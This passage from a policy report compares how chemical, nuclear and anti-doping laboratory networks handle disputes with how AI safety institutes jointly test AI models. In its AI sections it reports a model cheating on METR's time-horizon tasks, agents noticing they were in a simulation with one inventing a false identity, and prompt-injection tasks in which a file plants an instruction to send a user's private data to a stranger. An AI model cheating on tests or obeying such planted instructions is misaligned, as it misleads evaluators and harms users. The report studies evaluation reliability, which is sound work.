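Pakistan chose the components, so a failure to match would have proved little, because the dust in Iran might have come from other components. A match is much stronger evidence, since it is unlikely to happen by chance. The result also helped the accused state, which makes the laboratories look less like tools of its opponents. The wider dispute continued, and three weeks later the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because of years of undeclared nuclear work.

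A similar dispute arose in 2023, when swipes from Iran's Fordow plant contained particles enriched to 83.7 per cent, far above the declared 60 per cent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations while it was adjusting the enrichment process. By May the IAEA had judged its information consistent enough with that explanation to have no further questions. In both cases the measurement was not overturned, and the dispute was about how the particles had got there.

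### Uranium in the Syrian desert

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. The United States said it had been a nuclear reactor, and Syria said it was an ordinary military building. By the time IAEA inspectors arrived in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and built something else on the site. Swipe samples from the site nonetheless contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium.

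Syria suggested that the uranium came from the Israeli missiles. Uranium in weapons is usually depleted, meaning it has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. The IAEA considered Syria's explanation improbable because the particles' isotopes, chemistry and shape did not match those expected from munitions. Syria refused further visits to the site. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor, based on its layout, satellite images and Syrian purchases as well as the particles. The IAEA's Board voted 17 to 6 to refer Syria to the Security Council, with Russia and China against. The Council took no action.

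In 2024, Assad's government let the IAEA take samples at three other places thought to be connected with Dair Alzour. The IAEA reported in September 2025 that it had found particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. The new government, which had replaced Assad's by then, said it had no information that could explain the particles.

### Why more laboratories don't end the argument

Accused governments rarely maintained for long that competent laboratories had misidentified a substance. They usually argued that someone had planted it, that the samples were unreliable, or that somebody else was to blame. Sampling is easier to challenge than analysis because using more laboratories reduces the risk of misidentification but not the risk that someone tampered with the material before inspectors took it. If each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance of naming the wrong chemical, and their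 errors are independent, the chance that two laboratories are both wrong is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of tampering, that chance stays the same however many laboratories take part.

Russia could accept that the poison in Salisbury was A-234 without admitting anything, because the chemical's name did not identify the poisoner. Accepting a technical finding under an AI agreement might concede more. If a capability threshold triggers obligations, a developer's home state has much less left to dispute once it accepts the score. It could question whether evaluators tested the right version of the model, but it would also have a strong incentive to dispute the measurement itself. States may therefore be less willing to accept technical findings about AI than the chemical cases suggest.

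These cases are also a poor sample. They became famous because powerful states argued over them. The OPCW still calls on its laboratories regularly, as Noort said, mostly without public controversy. Some governments may have quietly accepted findings, or avoided cheating because they expected to be caught. But if several laboratories had made the same mistake in a real case, outsiders would probably never have found out. Outsiders also can't check whether a laboratory has ever reported a finding that hurt its own government, because the OPCW conceals which laboratories do the work.

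## How a laboratory loses its status, from the record of anti-doping laboratories

Sport, unlike chemical disarmament, has a proven case of an accredited laboratory hiding results for years to please its government. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), funded by governments and the Olympic movement, accredits about 30 laboratories to test athletes' urine and blood for banned substances. It announces each suspension and revocation, so its record is the best evidence on how an international body takes away a laboratory's status.

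### WADA's rules

An anti-doping laboratory needs two accreditations, one under ISO/IEC 17025 and one from WADA. WADA's has to be renewed often. *Accredited Laboratory*, a certificate WADA issued to an Austrian laboratory, covers only the calendar year 2026. Losing the ISO accreditation is a ground for losing WADA's, but a laboratory that loses WADA's doesn't automatically lose the ISO accreditation. When WADA suspended the laboratory in Bloemfontein, South Africa, the host university announced that the laboratory's ISO-accredited analysis would continue (Loader, 2024).

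WADA's *ISL* (2021), the laboratory standard in force until the end of 2026, provides for at least 15 blind and five double-blind samples a year. The blind samples come from WADA's supplier, so the laboratory knows they are tests. The double-blind samples come from an ordinary testing authority and look just like athletes' samples. Double-blind testing works because anti-doping laboratories receive a steady stream of coded bottles and can't tell which one is the test. An OPCW laboratory receives authentic samples too rarely for a test sample to pass as one, and an AI evaluator that tests a few well-known models a year would have the same problem.

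The penalties are in WADA's *International Standard for Laboratories* (2026), the edition that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Laboratories collect penalty points for errors, and one that reaches the maximum faces a restriction or suspension. Whatever its points, WADA's expert group must also recommend a sanction if a laboratory makes this many errors within 12 months:

| | In WADA's test samples alone | In test samples and athletes' samples together |
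| --- | --- | --- |
| False positives | 2 | 3 |
| False negatives | 3 | 4 |
| Both kinds combined | no separate limit | 4 |

WADA, like the OPCW, penalizes false positives more heavily than false negatives. Unlike the OPCW, it counts errors with the same cause as one error, so a laboratory that missed three substances because of one faulty method would have one error on its record.

WADA can restrict a laboratory from using a particular method, suspend it for up to six months (normally extendable to twelve), or revoke its accreditation. A suspended laboratory stops testing at once, sends unfinished samples elsewhere at its own expense and keeps taking the proficiency tests. A laboratory that loses its accreditation has to reapply as a new applicant.

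A laboratory can usually contest a proposed sanction before a three-member disciplinary committee. WADA's Director General appoints the members, who must be free of conflicts of interest. A laboratory expert on the committee may belong to WADA's own expert group, unless that group has already discussed the case. The committee makes a recommendation, and WADA's Executive Committee or its chair makes the final decision. The laboratory then has 21 days to appeal to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). This appeal matters more than the committee hearing because WADA does not control the court. A laboratory that has reached the maximum number of points gets no committee hearing and can only appeal to CAS.

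The rules also treat dishonesty differently from error. If WADA suspends a laboratory for failing to detect substances, it can limit re-examination of its samples to the type of test that failed. If the laboratory has violated the code of ethics, every sample in its custody must go to another laboratory, since dishonesty casts doubt on everything it holds.

### Suspensions for poor work

Between April and June 2016, WADA suspended laboratories in Lisbon, Beijing, Bloemfontein, Madrid and Rio de Janeiro. The Beijing laboratory had to complete five remedial steps, according to Infobae's *WADA suspends the accreditation of the Beijing Laboratory* (2021), a later copy of the announcement. WADA (2016) suspended the Madrid laboratory because Spain's anti-doping agency did not comply with the international code, not because of errors in the laboratory.

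In August 2017 the Paris laboratory reported its own mistake to WADA. Samples from bodybuilders, highly concentrated in steroids, had contaminated others, according to 20 Minutes' *Le laboratoire de Chatenay-Malabry suspendu jusqu'à six mois* (2017). WADA provisionally suspended the laboratory in September and in November set the suspension at up to six months. Punishing a laboratory for an error it has reported may discourage others from reporting theirs. The 2027 rules are gentler in one respect, because a laboratory whose false positive has harmed an athlete can avoid suspension by fixing the fault in time, although it must stop the affected tests immediately.

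WADA suspended the New Delhi laboratory's accreditation for up to six months on 20 August 2019. The Hindu reports that WADA had found flaws during a site visit, including in the isotope-ratio method, which shows whether a steroid came from the athlete's own body or from outside. The Bloemfontein laboratory had trouble with the same difficult method. WADA revoked its accreditation in June 2017, along with that of the laboratory in Almaty, Kazakhstan, because neither had corrected its faults (Sport24's *WADA shuts Bloem lab over irregularities* (2017)). Bloemfontein later regained its accreditation, but WADA restricted its use of the isotope-ratio method in September 2023. WADA suspended the laboratory on 1 March 2024 and later extended the suspension by six months, as FrancsJeux (2024) reported. In May 2025, WADA revoked its accreditation a second time.

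WADA enforces its rules, including against laboratories in China, India and France. But most of these cases involved poor work, which inspections and test samples detect well.

### Moscow and Sochi

In December 2014 the German broadcaster ARD showed a documentary in which Vitaly Stepanov, a former employee of Russia's anti-doping agency, and his wife Yuliya, a runner, described organised doping in Russian athletics. WADA asked the Moscow laboratory to keep its stored samples. Its director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had 1,417 of them destroyed before WADA's inspectors arrived. In November 2015 an independent commission set up by WADA concluded that he had a central role in covering up positive tests.

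WADA suspended the Moscow laboratory on 10 November, the day after the commission published its report, and revoked its accreditation on 15 April 2016. WADA (2016) cited non-compliance with the laboratory standard, in much the same wording it used for laboratories with technical faults. The laboratory accepted the decision.

The full story came out only afterwards. Rodchenkov had moved to the United States, and in May 2016 he described the scheme to the *New York Times*. WADA commissioned an investigation by Richard McLaren, a Canadian lawyer, who published his findings in July and December.

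McLaren found that the laboratory used two methods. In Moscow, its chemists tested samples as usual but told the sports ministry when they found a banned substance in a Russian athlete's urine, before reporting it. If the ministry wanted to protect the athlete, the laboratory recorded a negative result. The scheme ran from 2011 to August 2015 and benefited more than 1,000 athletes, according to Daily Maverick's *The complex world of anti-doping politics makes it harder to catch cheats* (2026).

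That was too risky at the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, where foreign specialists worked in the laboratory, so the Russians swapped the urine before anyone analysed it. At night, staff passed bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. Security officers had found a way to open the supposedly tamper-proof caps. The conspirators refilled the bottles with clean urine the athletes had provided months earlier, and added salt or water to match the density recorded when the original sample was taken.

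### Why tests of competence missed it

The Moscow scheme depended on competent chemists, because the laboratory had to find a banned substance before it could hide it. In a blind test, the laboratory had every reason to report what it found. A double-blind sample probably would not have exposed the scheme either, because the ministry protected particular athletes and the sample would not have belonged to any of them.

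Even a laboratory that hid results at random would be hard to catch with double-blind samples. If it concealed one in ten of the banned substances it found, and all five of a year's double-blind samples contained one, it would have a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of concealing at least one of the five. Its chance of concealing three or more, enough to trigger a sanction under the 2027 rules, would be below 1 per cent. Any results it did conceal would look like ordinary mistakes.

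WADA had threatened to suspend the Moscow laboratory in November 2013 over the reliability of its work. The remedy was to bring in outside quality experts, which does not stop a laboratory from finding the correct result and reporting a different one.

Athletes' samples are also divided into an A and a B bottle. Under the 2021 standard, the athlete or an independent witness checks the seal of the B bottle before the laboratory opens it. This protects athletes against false accusations but does not prevent a cover-up, because the B bottle is normally analysed only after a positive A result, and usually by the same laboratory. In Sochi, a second laboratory would not have detected the doping either, because both bottles held clean urine by the time they were tested.

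### What revealed it

Investigators knew what to look for from Rodchenkov's account. Forensic specialists found scratches inside the caps of bottles from Sochi, consistent with someone having forced the bottles open. Some samples contained more salt than a human body could produce, and two from female ice hockey players contained male DNA. A routine drug test would not detect any of these signs.

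The laboratory's database provided separate evidence. WADA obtained a copy from a whistleblower in 2017. Russia handed over the official version in January 2019, along with stored samples, under the agreement that had reinstated its anti-doping agency. WADA compared the two and found that someone had deleted or altered records of positive tests in the official version. The whistleblower's copy served as a check, like one part of a split sample, because the people who changed the official version could not reach it. In February 2026 WADA's president said the Moscow material had led to sanctions against 298 athletes, according to Nemzeti Sport's *Eddig 298 orosz sportolót büntetett meg a WADA a moszkvai adatbázis alapján* (2026).

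Proving that a laboratory cheated doesn't show which of its results were false. An Olympic commission banned 43 Russian athletes for life over doping at the Sochi Games. On appeal, 30 had their sanctions overturned, mostly because evidence of a general scheme did not prove that the particular athlete had taken part. Another 12 had the violation confirmed but the ban reduced to exclusion from the 2018 Winter Games. If an AI evaluator turned out to have suppressed results, governments would probably have to retest every model it had cleared.

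### Can a network test for honesty?

A proficient laboratory can still be dishonest, but some checks can catch it. Under the 2027 standard, WADA may inspect without warning or in response to a tip-off, and may remove samples for analysis elsewhere. Sending a random selection of "negative" samples to a second laboratory would have exposed the Moscow method, because the drugs were still in the urine, which is presumably why Rodchenkov had so many bottles destroyed. Such retesting would not have exposed the exchange in Sochi.

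The 2027 rules also require laboratories to be administratively and operationally independent. That should make it harder for a ministry to give them orders, though it may not deter a security service.

Tampering can also happen before a sample reaches a laboratory. In 2026 WADA and World Rugby confirmed that Georgian players had swapped their samples, according to Sports.ru's *WADA заявило об утрате доверия к Антидопинговому агентству Грузии*. WADA took possession of samples from other Georgian sports and had experts check those athletes' biological records.

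Proficiency tests still make dishonesty harder, because a laboratory with an excellent record can less easily pass off a concealed result as an ordinary miss. For AI evaluators, the practical equivalent of the stored sample would be a complete record of each test, kept where neither the evaluator nor its government could alter it. The network would also need to protect staff who report pressure. In Moscow, the people who knew about the concealment were inside the system, and the main witness had to leave the country.

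### Where the samples go

When WADA suspends a laboratory, its customers have to use another one. Only the United States, Germany, Spain and China have two accredited laboratories, according to China Daily's *Shanghai Anti-Doping Lab earns WADA accreditation* (2025), so customers in other countries have to send their samples abroad.

The Bloemfontein laboratory was the only accredited one in Africa. Africanews (2024) lists a laboratory in Qatar, 6,600 kilometres away, among the nearest alternatives. Medicine Hat News' *Africa’s only anti-doping lab has status revoked by WADA for testing flaws* (2025) points out that long journeys make samples more likely to degrade and become useless. The head of South Africa's anti-doping institute told Daily Maverick that costs had risen by 45 to 65 per cent while the government's grant stayed the same. If the full cost of a test rose by that much, the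 same budget pays for 31 to 39 per cent fewer tests. Removing an unreliable laboratory made each result more trustworthy but also made athletes less likely to be tested.

The alternative also has to be acceptable to the country concerned. Russia still has no accredited laboratory, and its athletes' samples go abroad, according to Sportnet's *Antidopingová agentúra sľubuje ostražitosť pri kontrole Rusov*. Russia accepts this because its athletes want to compete. A government may be much less willing to let a foreign evaluator examine its most advanced AI model. If it refuses, suspending the home evaluator could end testing of that model. An agreement would need to name substitute evaluators in advance and secure their right of access.

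### The political cost

WADA announced the Rio laboratory's suspension 42 days before the Summer Olympics opened there, according to theScore's *WADA suspends accreditation of Rio doping laboratory*. It went ahead even though the timing was embarrassing for the hosts, then reinstated the laboratory about two weeks before the Games. The deadline may have sped up the repairs or made the inspectors more lenient, and outsiders can't tell which.

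WADA can make such decisions partly because a country that leaves risks its place in international sport. But WADA still depends on governments for money. The United States has withheld its annual dues, now $3.6 million, after accusing WADA of being too lenient over Russian doping and over 23 Chinese swimmers who tested positive in 2021. WADA rejects the accusation, and Daily Maverick quotes its spokesperson saying that no organisation has been tougher on Russia. A supervising body can therefore lose funds for seeming too lenient as well as for being too strict. An AI network would be safer if members paid several years in advance and could not withhold money over a single decision.

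Politics can also prevent a laboratory from regaining its accreditation. WADA's president told AFP that the war in Ukraine made it impossible even to consider accrediting a Russian laboratory again, according to Sportnet. WADA would first have to audit Russia's anti-doping agency in Moscow, and it cannot send a team there.

### The OPCW's milder approach

The OPCW keeps suspended laboratories on its list and restores their full status once they earn good grades, with no equivalent of WADA's usual twelve-month limit on suspensions. It needs only two laboratories for a case and had 25 in good standing in March 2026, so a weak one can stay suspended without delaying work or putting states at risk.

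An AI network would do well to copy how the OPCW handles honest errors. Good evaluators will be scarce at first, and those that fail a test because their methods have fallen behind should have a reason to improve and try again. If an evaluator deliberately hides a result, the network should remove it, allow an appeal to an outside body and review its past work, because better grades on later tests wouldn't show that the evaluator had become honest. The OPCW can also remove a laboratory for cheating, but outsiders can't tell whether it has ever done so, because it doesn't publish its reasons.

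## What happens when several evaluators test the same AI model

Government institutes have tested the same AI models together three times, through the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science). These exercises are the closest thing in AI to an interlaboratory comparison. They were meant to compare methods, so no institute received a grade. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) searched for a later exercise and had found none by October 2026.

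| | First (pilot), November 2024 | Second, February 2025 | Third, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading members | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore and Japan; United Kingdom for hacking | Singapore; United Kingdom for hacking |
| Other members with a recorded role | None named | Seven | Seven |
| Models | Llama-3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Two unnamed models for fraud and data leaks, two for hacking |
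| Tasks | School maths, reading, general knowledge | Harmful requests, hacking | Fraud and data leaks by agents, hacking |
| Languages | English, with 14 languages in one test | Ten | Nine |

### Three institutes and three scores

In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives their results on two public tests. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD 2.0 contains questions about short texts, including some that the texts don't answer.

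| | GSM8K, first result | GSM8K, after corrections | SQuAD 2.0 | Prompting on SQuAD 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, detailed instructions, step-by-step reasoning |

On the maths test, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but Singapore's first score was more than six points below the American one. The institutes shared their code and logs, read the model's answers together and found two causes. Their software extracted the final answer in different ways, and they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers. After the corrections, Singapore's score was 96.2 per cent.

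A six-point gap is large so near the top of the scale, since it changed Singapore's result from one wrong answer in ten to one in 26. Singapore's corrected score was within 0.2 points of the American score, and these two institutes had used the same eight examples. The British score was still 1.6 points below the American one, about twice the standard error of the difference if the published margins are standard errors, so the choice of examples may have had a small effect.

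The institutes found these mistakes because they were willing to show one another their code. Rival states might refuse to do so, and in the same situation they would have three scores and no way to tell which was wrong.

The scores on SQuAD 2.0 differed because the institutes deliberately prompted the model differently to see how much it mattered, and the Americans spent extra time improving their instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, almost 19 times the standard error of the difference. If an agreement had set a threshold of 80, the American institute would have found that the model was covered and the other two would have found that it was not, even though none of them had made an error.

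The network suggested reporting the range of scores across prompting methods and deciding on methods before testing, for instance by registering the experiment in advance. Registration would matter even more if the evaluators were rivals, because an evaluator that tries several prompts and then picks which result to report can more or less choose its score.

### Who decides whether an answer is harmful

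The second exercise dealt with requests for harmful help. Unlike answers to maths problems, responses to these requests can't be checked against a right answer, so somebody has to judge them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran them all on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged the responses, then people at the member institutes judged them again.

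The human reviewers disagreed with the judge model on about 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu ones and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin ones. The rate was 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. The disagreements most often arose when the judge model accepted a response that opened with a warning but then provided the harmful help.

Human verdicts also depend on the annotator's country. The Canadian institute, which handled Cantonese, judged responses by Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test respect for copyright using T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but the poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so the request was harmless there. In a country with a longer copyright term, the same response might count as a violation, and better training for annotators would not remove this difference.

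The third exercise tested agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. In one type of task, the user asks for something innocent, but a file the agent has to read contains a planted instruction to send the user's private data to a stranger. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 156 tasks in each language, with simulated tools. This time two judge models were used, and they disagreed with people on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. The judge models were usually too lenient, except in Mandarin, so their errors would push a model's score in one direction instead of cancelling out.

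Much of the increase in disagreement is probably because agents' behaviour is harder to judge than a written answer. Some of it may come from better procedure. After the second exercise, participants asked the organisers to keep the judge models' verdicts off the annotators' main sheet, so that annotators would not be influenced by them. The lower figures in the second exercise may therefore understate how often people would have disagreed if they had not seen the verdicts.

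Many of the disagreements were about what counts as harm. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, people failed it for having started, while some judge models passed it because it had not finished. The institutes also had to discuss whether an agent may send a patient's personal data to a doctor without anonymizing it.

A model can also score well on safety because it is less capable. In the data-leak tasks, one model did 8 points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team noticed that the models often failed to use their tools in Farsi, and suspected that this one was less able to follow the planted instructions rather than more careful. If so, it would become less safe as its Farsi improved.

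Even the finished report by Seah and colleagues gives two figures for one model's pass rate in English, 57.1 per cent in the Canadian section and 60 per cent in the French one. Perhaps the two teams handled unassessable responses differently.

### Which settings mattered in the hacking tests

The institutes applied what they learned in the pilot to the second exercise, which tested hacking. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), they agreed on prompts beforehand and used common software, so they did not have to reconcile their results afterwards. Britain ran the tests, allowing ten attempts per task and up to 100 messages per attempt.

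In the third exercise, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests on two open models, E and F. They used two benchmarks, Intercode with 79 tasks and the much harder Cybench with 40. In each task, the model has to solve a security puzzle to find a hidden string of text. The institutes first ran a common baseline with the same tools, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Then they changed one setting at a time.

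| Change | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Extra reasoning instructions or a worked example | Not significant, though average scores fell by up to six points |
| Removing one of the main tools | Slightly lower scores, much higher token use |
| Doubling the token budget | Almost none |
| Ten attempts per task instead of five | Little further gain in precision |
| Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E's average score on Intercode fell by 39 per cent; Model F was much less sensitive |

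In the International Network's third joint testing exercise, the small design changes the institutes tried mostly did not affect results significantly. The report on the exercise described this as somewhat unexpected. The European Commission's announcement, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025), says that such changes can significantly affect results. However, the institutes changed only a few settings and tested only two fairly weak models.

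Temperature controls how much randomness a model uses in choosing its next word. Model F was protected by two further settings that restricted it to the more likely words, while Model E had no such restriction. So two evaluators could report the same temperature and still have tested under different conditions. (The report's list of key findings says that Model F was the sensitive one, evidently by mistake, since the detailed analyses all point to Model E.)

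Removing a tool had little effect on scores because the models found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. However, without the Python tool, token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F, so an evaluator with a small token budget would probably have recorded a much larger drop in scores. The budget was generous for these models, which gained very little beyond a million tokens, but stronger models may gain more from extra tokens. The International Network's guide to good practice refers evaluators to later British work on hacking tasks, in which larger budgets led to higher success rates.

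The choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. In one set of baseline runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5 per cent of attempts on Intercode and 10.5 per cent on Cybench, although both benchmarks test hacking. An agreement that set a threshold of 50 per cent for "hacking ability" without naming the test would let each side pick the benchmark that suited it.

The scoring rule would also affect the results. On Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some but not all of its ten attempts, and Model E did the same on 39. For each model, about half the tasks would therefore count as solved if one success were enough, but as unsolved if every attempt had to succeed.

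### When the test itself is faulty

Both models failed Intercode's task 7 in all ten attempts. The task required a file from the internet, which the institutes could open in an ordinary browser, but the models' virtual machine could not find the website. In task 79, four of ten attempts failed because the instructions called a file "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py".

A keyword search found signs of trouble with the virtual machine in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. Seah and colleagues point out that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, which a stronger model would probably have found. But the reported success rates may still be too low, and by a different amount for each model.

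In the tasks on fraud and data leaks, a simulated version of the code-sharing site GitHub rejected search terms that the real site accepts, so agents that used it correctly got errors. Some agents also detected that they were in a simulation. One produced a false identity and then cautioned people to use such simulations responsibly.

Much more prestigious tests contain faulty items too. In June 2026 the research institute Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The update dealt with errors in 42 per cent of all problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

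Comparing evaluators won't necessarily reveal this kind of error. If three institutes all run task 79 with the wrong file name, they may get very similar results, and their agreement will make the score look more reliable than it is. A common protocol makes this more likely because it gives everyone the same fault. The OPCW's organisers know what they put in a sample, but people have to check an AI benchmark's answer key. A network would need to try out its test items before using them, preferably with evaluators from several states reading the records of failed attempts.

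### Two honest evaluators at a threshold

Even with a perfect test and identical methods, evaluators would disagree somewhat by chance. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50 per cent and two evaluators each give it 100 independent tasks. Each score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, and the difference between the scores has a standard error √2 times as large, or about 7 points. The two evaluators would therefore differ by more than about 14 points one time in twenty.

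If the threshold is 50 per cent, each evaluator has roughly an even chance of finding that the model reaches it, so two evaluators will give opposite verdicts about half the time. The next table shows how the rate of disagreement changes with the model's true success rate and the number of tasks.

| True success rate | Opposite verdicts with 100 tasks each | Opposite verdicts with 1,000 tasks each |
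| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 52% | 43% | 18% |
| 55% | 23% | Less than 1% |
| 60% | 3% | Less than 1% |

More tasks help a lot when a model is a few points from the threshold, but not when it is exactly on it. Developers might aim for a score just below the threshold, which would make close cases more common than they would be by chance.

The calculation assumes that each evaluator draws its own tasks. If both use the same tasks, neither can get an easier set by chance, so their scores will usually be closer together. How much closer depends on the model. The scores will be identical if the model always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, but sharing tasks makes no difference if it has an even chance on every task. The models in the third exercise were somewhere in between, since about half of the Intercode tasks were solved on some attempts and not on others. The drawback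 of sharing tasks is that an unusually easy or hard set will make both evaluators' scores wrong in the same direction.

When evaluators use different methods, running more tasks can make them more likely to disagree. Suppose a model would average 55 per cent with one evaluator, who prompts it skilfully, and 45 per cent with another, a gap about the size of the one on SQuAD 2.0. The two would reach opposite verdicts 73 per cent of the time with 100 tasks each, and more than 99 per cent of the time with 1,000 tasks each.

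### One model, several defensible scores

Scores can differ far more than this, even when a single organisation does all the testing. METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR gave time horizons of 11.3, 71 and more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted cheating by the model, and called none of them robust.

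The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. If an agreement set its threshold at 40 hours, the model would be covered under two of the counting methods but not the third. More than one of these methods can be defended. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task as intended, but if the concern is hacking, the test should also measure skill at finding loopholes.

ARC Prize, a foundation that tests models on unfamiliar puzzles, had a similar result with a different cause. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. ARC Prize prefers the standard harness for comparisons because it treats every company's models alike. The harness with OpenAI's features is arguably a better guide to what the model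 can do for someone who has access to them.

The higher score seems more relevant to a safety threshold. But if a rule required evaluators to test each model with its developer's best harness, they would depend on the developer to supply it. The developer might prefer a low score and would have no reason to provide anything better than the standard harness.

### What a shared protocol can and can't settle

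A shared protocol could have prevented Singapore's first maths result from coming out too low. It could also set the same sampling settings, token budget and task versions for every evaluator. Differences like these are ordinary sources of scatter, and laboratories in other fields also use shared protocols to deal with them. The pilot suggests that evaluators who cooperate can remove most of this scatter within weeks.

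Whether cheating counts, how much effort to put into testing, and whether half-finished fraud is fraud are separate questions. A protocol can answer them, but somebody has to choose the answers, and the choice changes what the score means. States' disagreements over these choices would also be predictable. A state with a very strong model would benefit from a rule that counts cheating as failure, a standard harness and a small budget, while its rivals would benefit from the reverse. Whenever negotiators discussed methods, they would therefore also be bargaining over how strict the threshold is, even if they had already agreed on the number.

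It would help to settle these questions before anyone knows which models the answers will affect, as the IAEA's experts did with their target values. That is harder in AI because each side can privately run a proposed test on its own models before deciding whether to support it.

### Who ran the tests

An interlaboratory comparison needs several laboratories to take measurements, but few members of this network did much of the measuring. According to Adan and colleagues' review of the reports, Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises and Australia in two. Canada and Kenya have no recorded runs, but both translated prompts and judged responses. Kenya also wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, and Singapore ran them.

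Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the reports may leave out some of the participants' work, and that the records can't show whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. National income doesn't explain the pattern, since Canada is rich. They also note that the automated judges in the third exercise were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The countries best placed to notice this problem had the least say over the judges, since India is not a member of the network and Kenya had no control over them.

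The division of work also made errors harder to detect. Singapore's mistakes in the pilot were discovered because two other institutes had run the same test. In the second exercise, Singapore ran the harmful requests in all ten languages, and only Japan and Australia repeated any of them, in Japanese and Mandarin, so a similar mistake in the other languages would have been much easier to miss. In the third exercise, three institutes ran the hacking tests, but the main results compare models and settings rather than institutes.

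In an AI network that divided work this way, one laboratory would do the testing and the others would review it, whereas the OPCW's laboratories each do their own analysis. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in joint testing have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. The case for this is even stronger in a treaty network, because a government that has only read another state's results has little reason to trust them.

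### What the network has agreed

After a meeting in San Diego in 2025, the network listed what its members agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute, gives eight points. Evaluators should

- decide what an evaluation is for before they run it,
- describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work,
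- test for best or typical performance, depending on the purpose,
- check the quality of their results, for example by reading the models' transcripts,
- report each evaluation separately,
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists,
- state uncertainty and test under realistic conditions, and
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of this would be uncontroversial in any laboratory, but the five open questions would cause more trouble for a treaty. Members had not agreed on whether an evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability leads to harm, what evaluators with limited resources should do first, how much evaluators should disclose, how flexible a reporting template should be, or how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. ARC Prize's two scores raise the last of these questions.

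The members had completed their guide to good practice by the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. Its advice on comparability is that evaluators should always score every model's answers the same way, but can use different prompts and settings to obtain them, because a prompt that suits one model may be a poor test of what another can do. This advice is sensible, but it lets evaluators vary the part of the process that produced the 9.4-point gap in the pilot.

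The guide deals with this mainly through documentation. Evaluators should record what they changed during elicitation, why, and what effect it had. They should keep full logs of the model's work and the judge model's verdicts. They should also record the exact version of the model, the company hosting it, the code and all the settings. With such records, two institutes that disagreed could trace the cause, as the three in the pilot did. The guide doesn't say whose result should stand if both followed the rules. It also doesn't say whether a cheaper version of an evaluation is good practice, which would matter to countries with small budgets.

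Members have since written about some of the open questions. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Singapore discussed how to test whole systems, and France proposed starting with light tests to see whether deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada argued for as much openness as possible, except about details that would help people misuse a model or let developers train on the test questions. That exception would cover much of what a suspicious government would ask to see in a dispute about weapons or hacking. These are individual members' views, not agreed positions. The network plans to work next on good practice for testing agents.

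The guide's advice on checking early results would not suit a treaty. To catch hosting companies that run a weakened model, the guide tells evaluators to check that their early results roughly match the developer's own scores or other published evaluations, and to investigate any large gap. This works well for catching technical faults when the developer wants a high score. But under an agreement in which high scores bring obligations, a developer might publish a low score, and an evaluator who got the same low result would take the match as a sign that everything was working.

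## Whether a model can be split and sealed like a sample

The OPCW and the IAEA can send a sample to several laboratories and keep some in reserve because their inspectors physically hold the material. An AI model is mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets during training and keeps on its own computers. A file is in some ways much easier to divide and seal than a jar of soil. The difficulties are getting the right file and finding a place to test it that both sides accept.

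### Copies and fingerprints

Copies of a model file are identical, and evaluators can test them without using them up. A chemist can divide a sample only into nearly identical parts, and each analysis consumes some of the material. A stored model also does not decay, so evaluators can test the same model in ten years if someone keeps the software and a computer that can run it.

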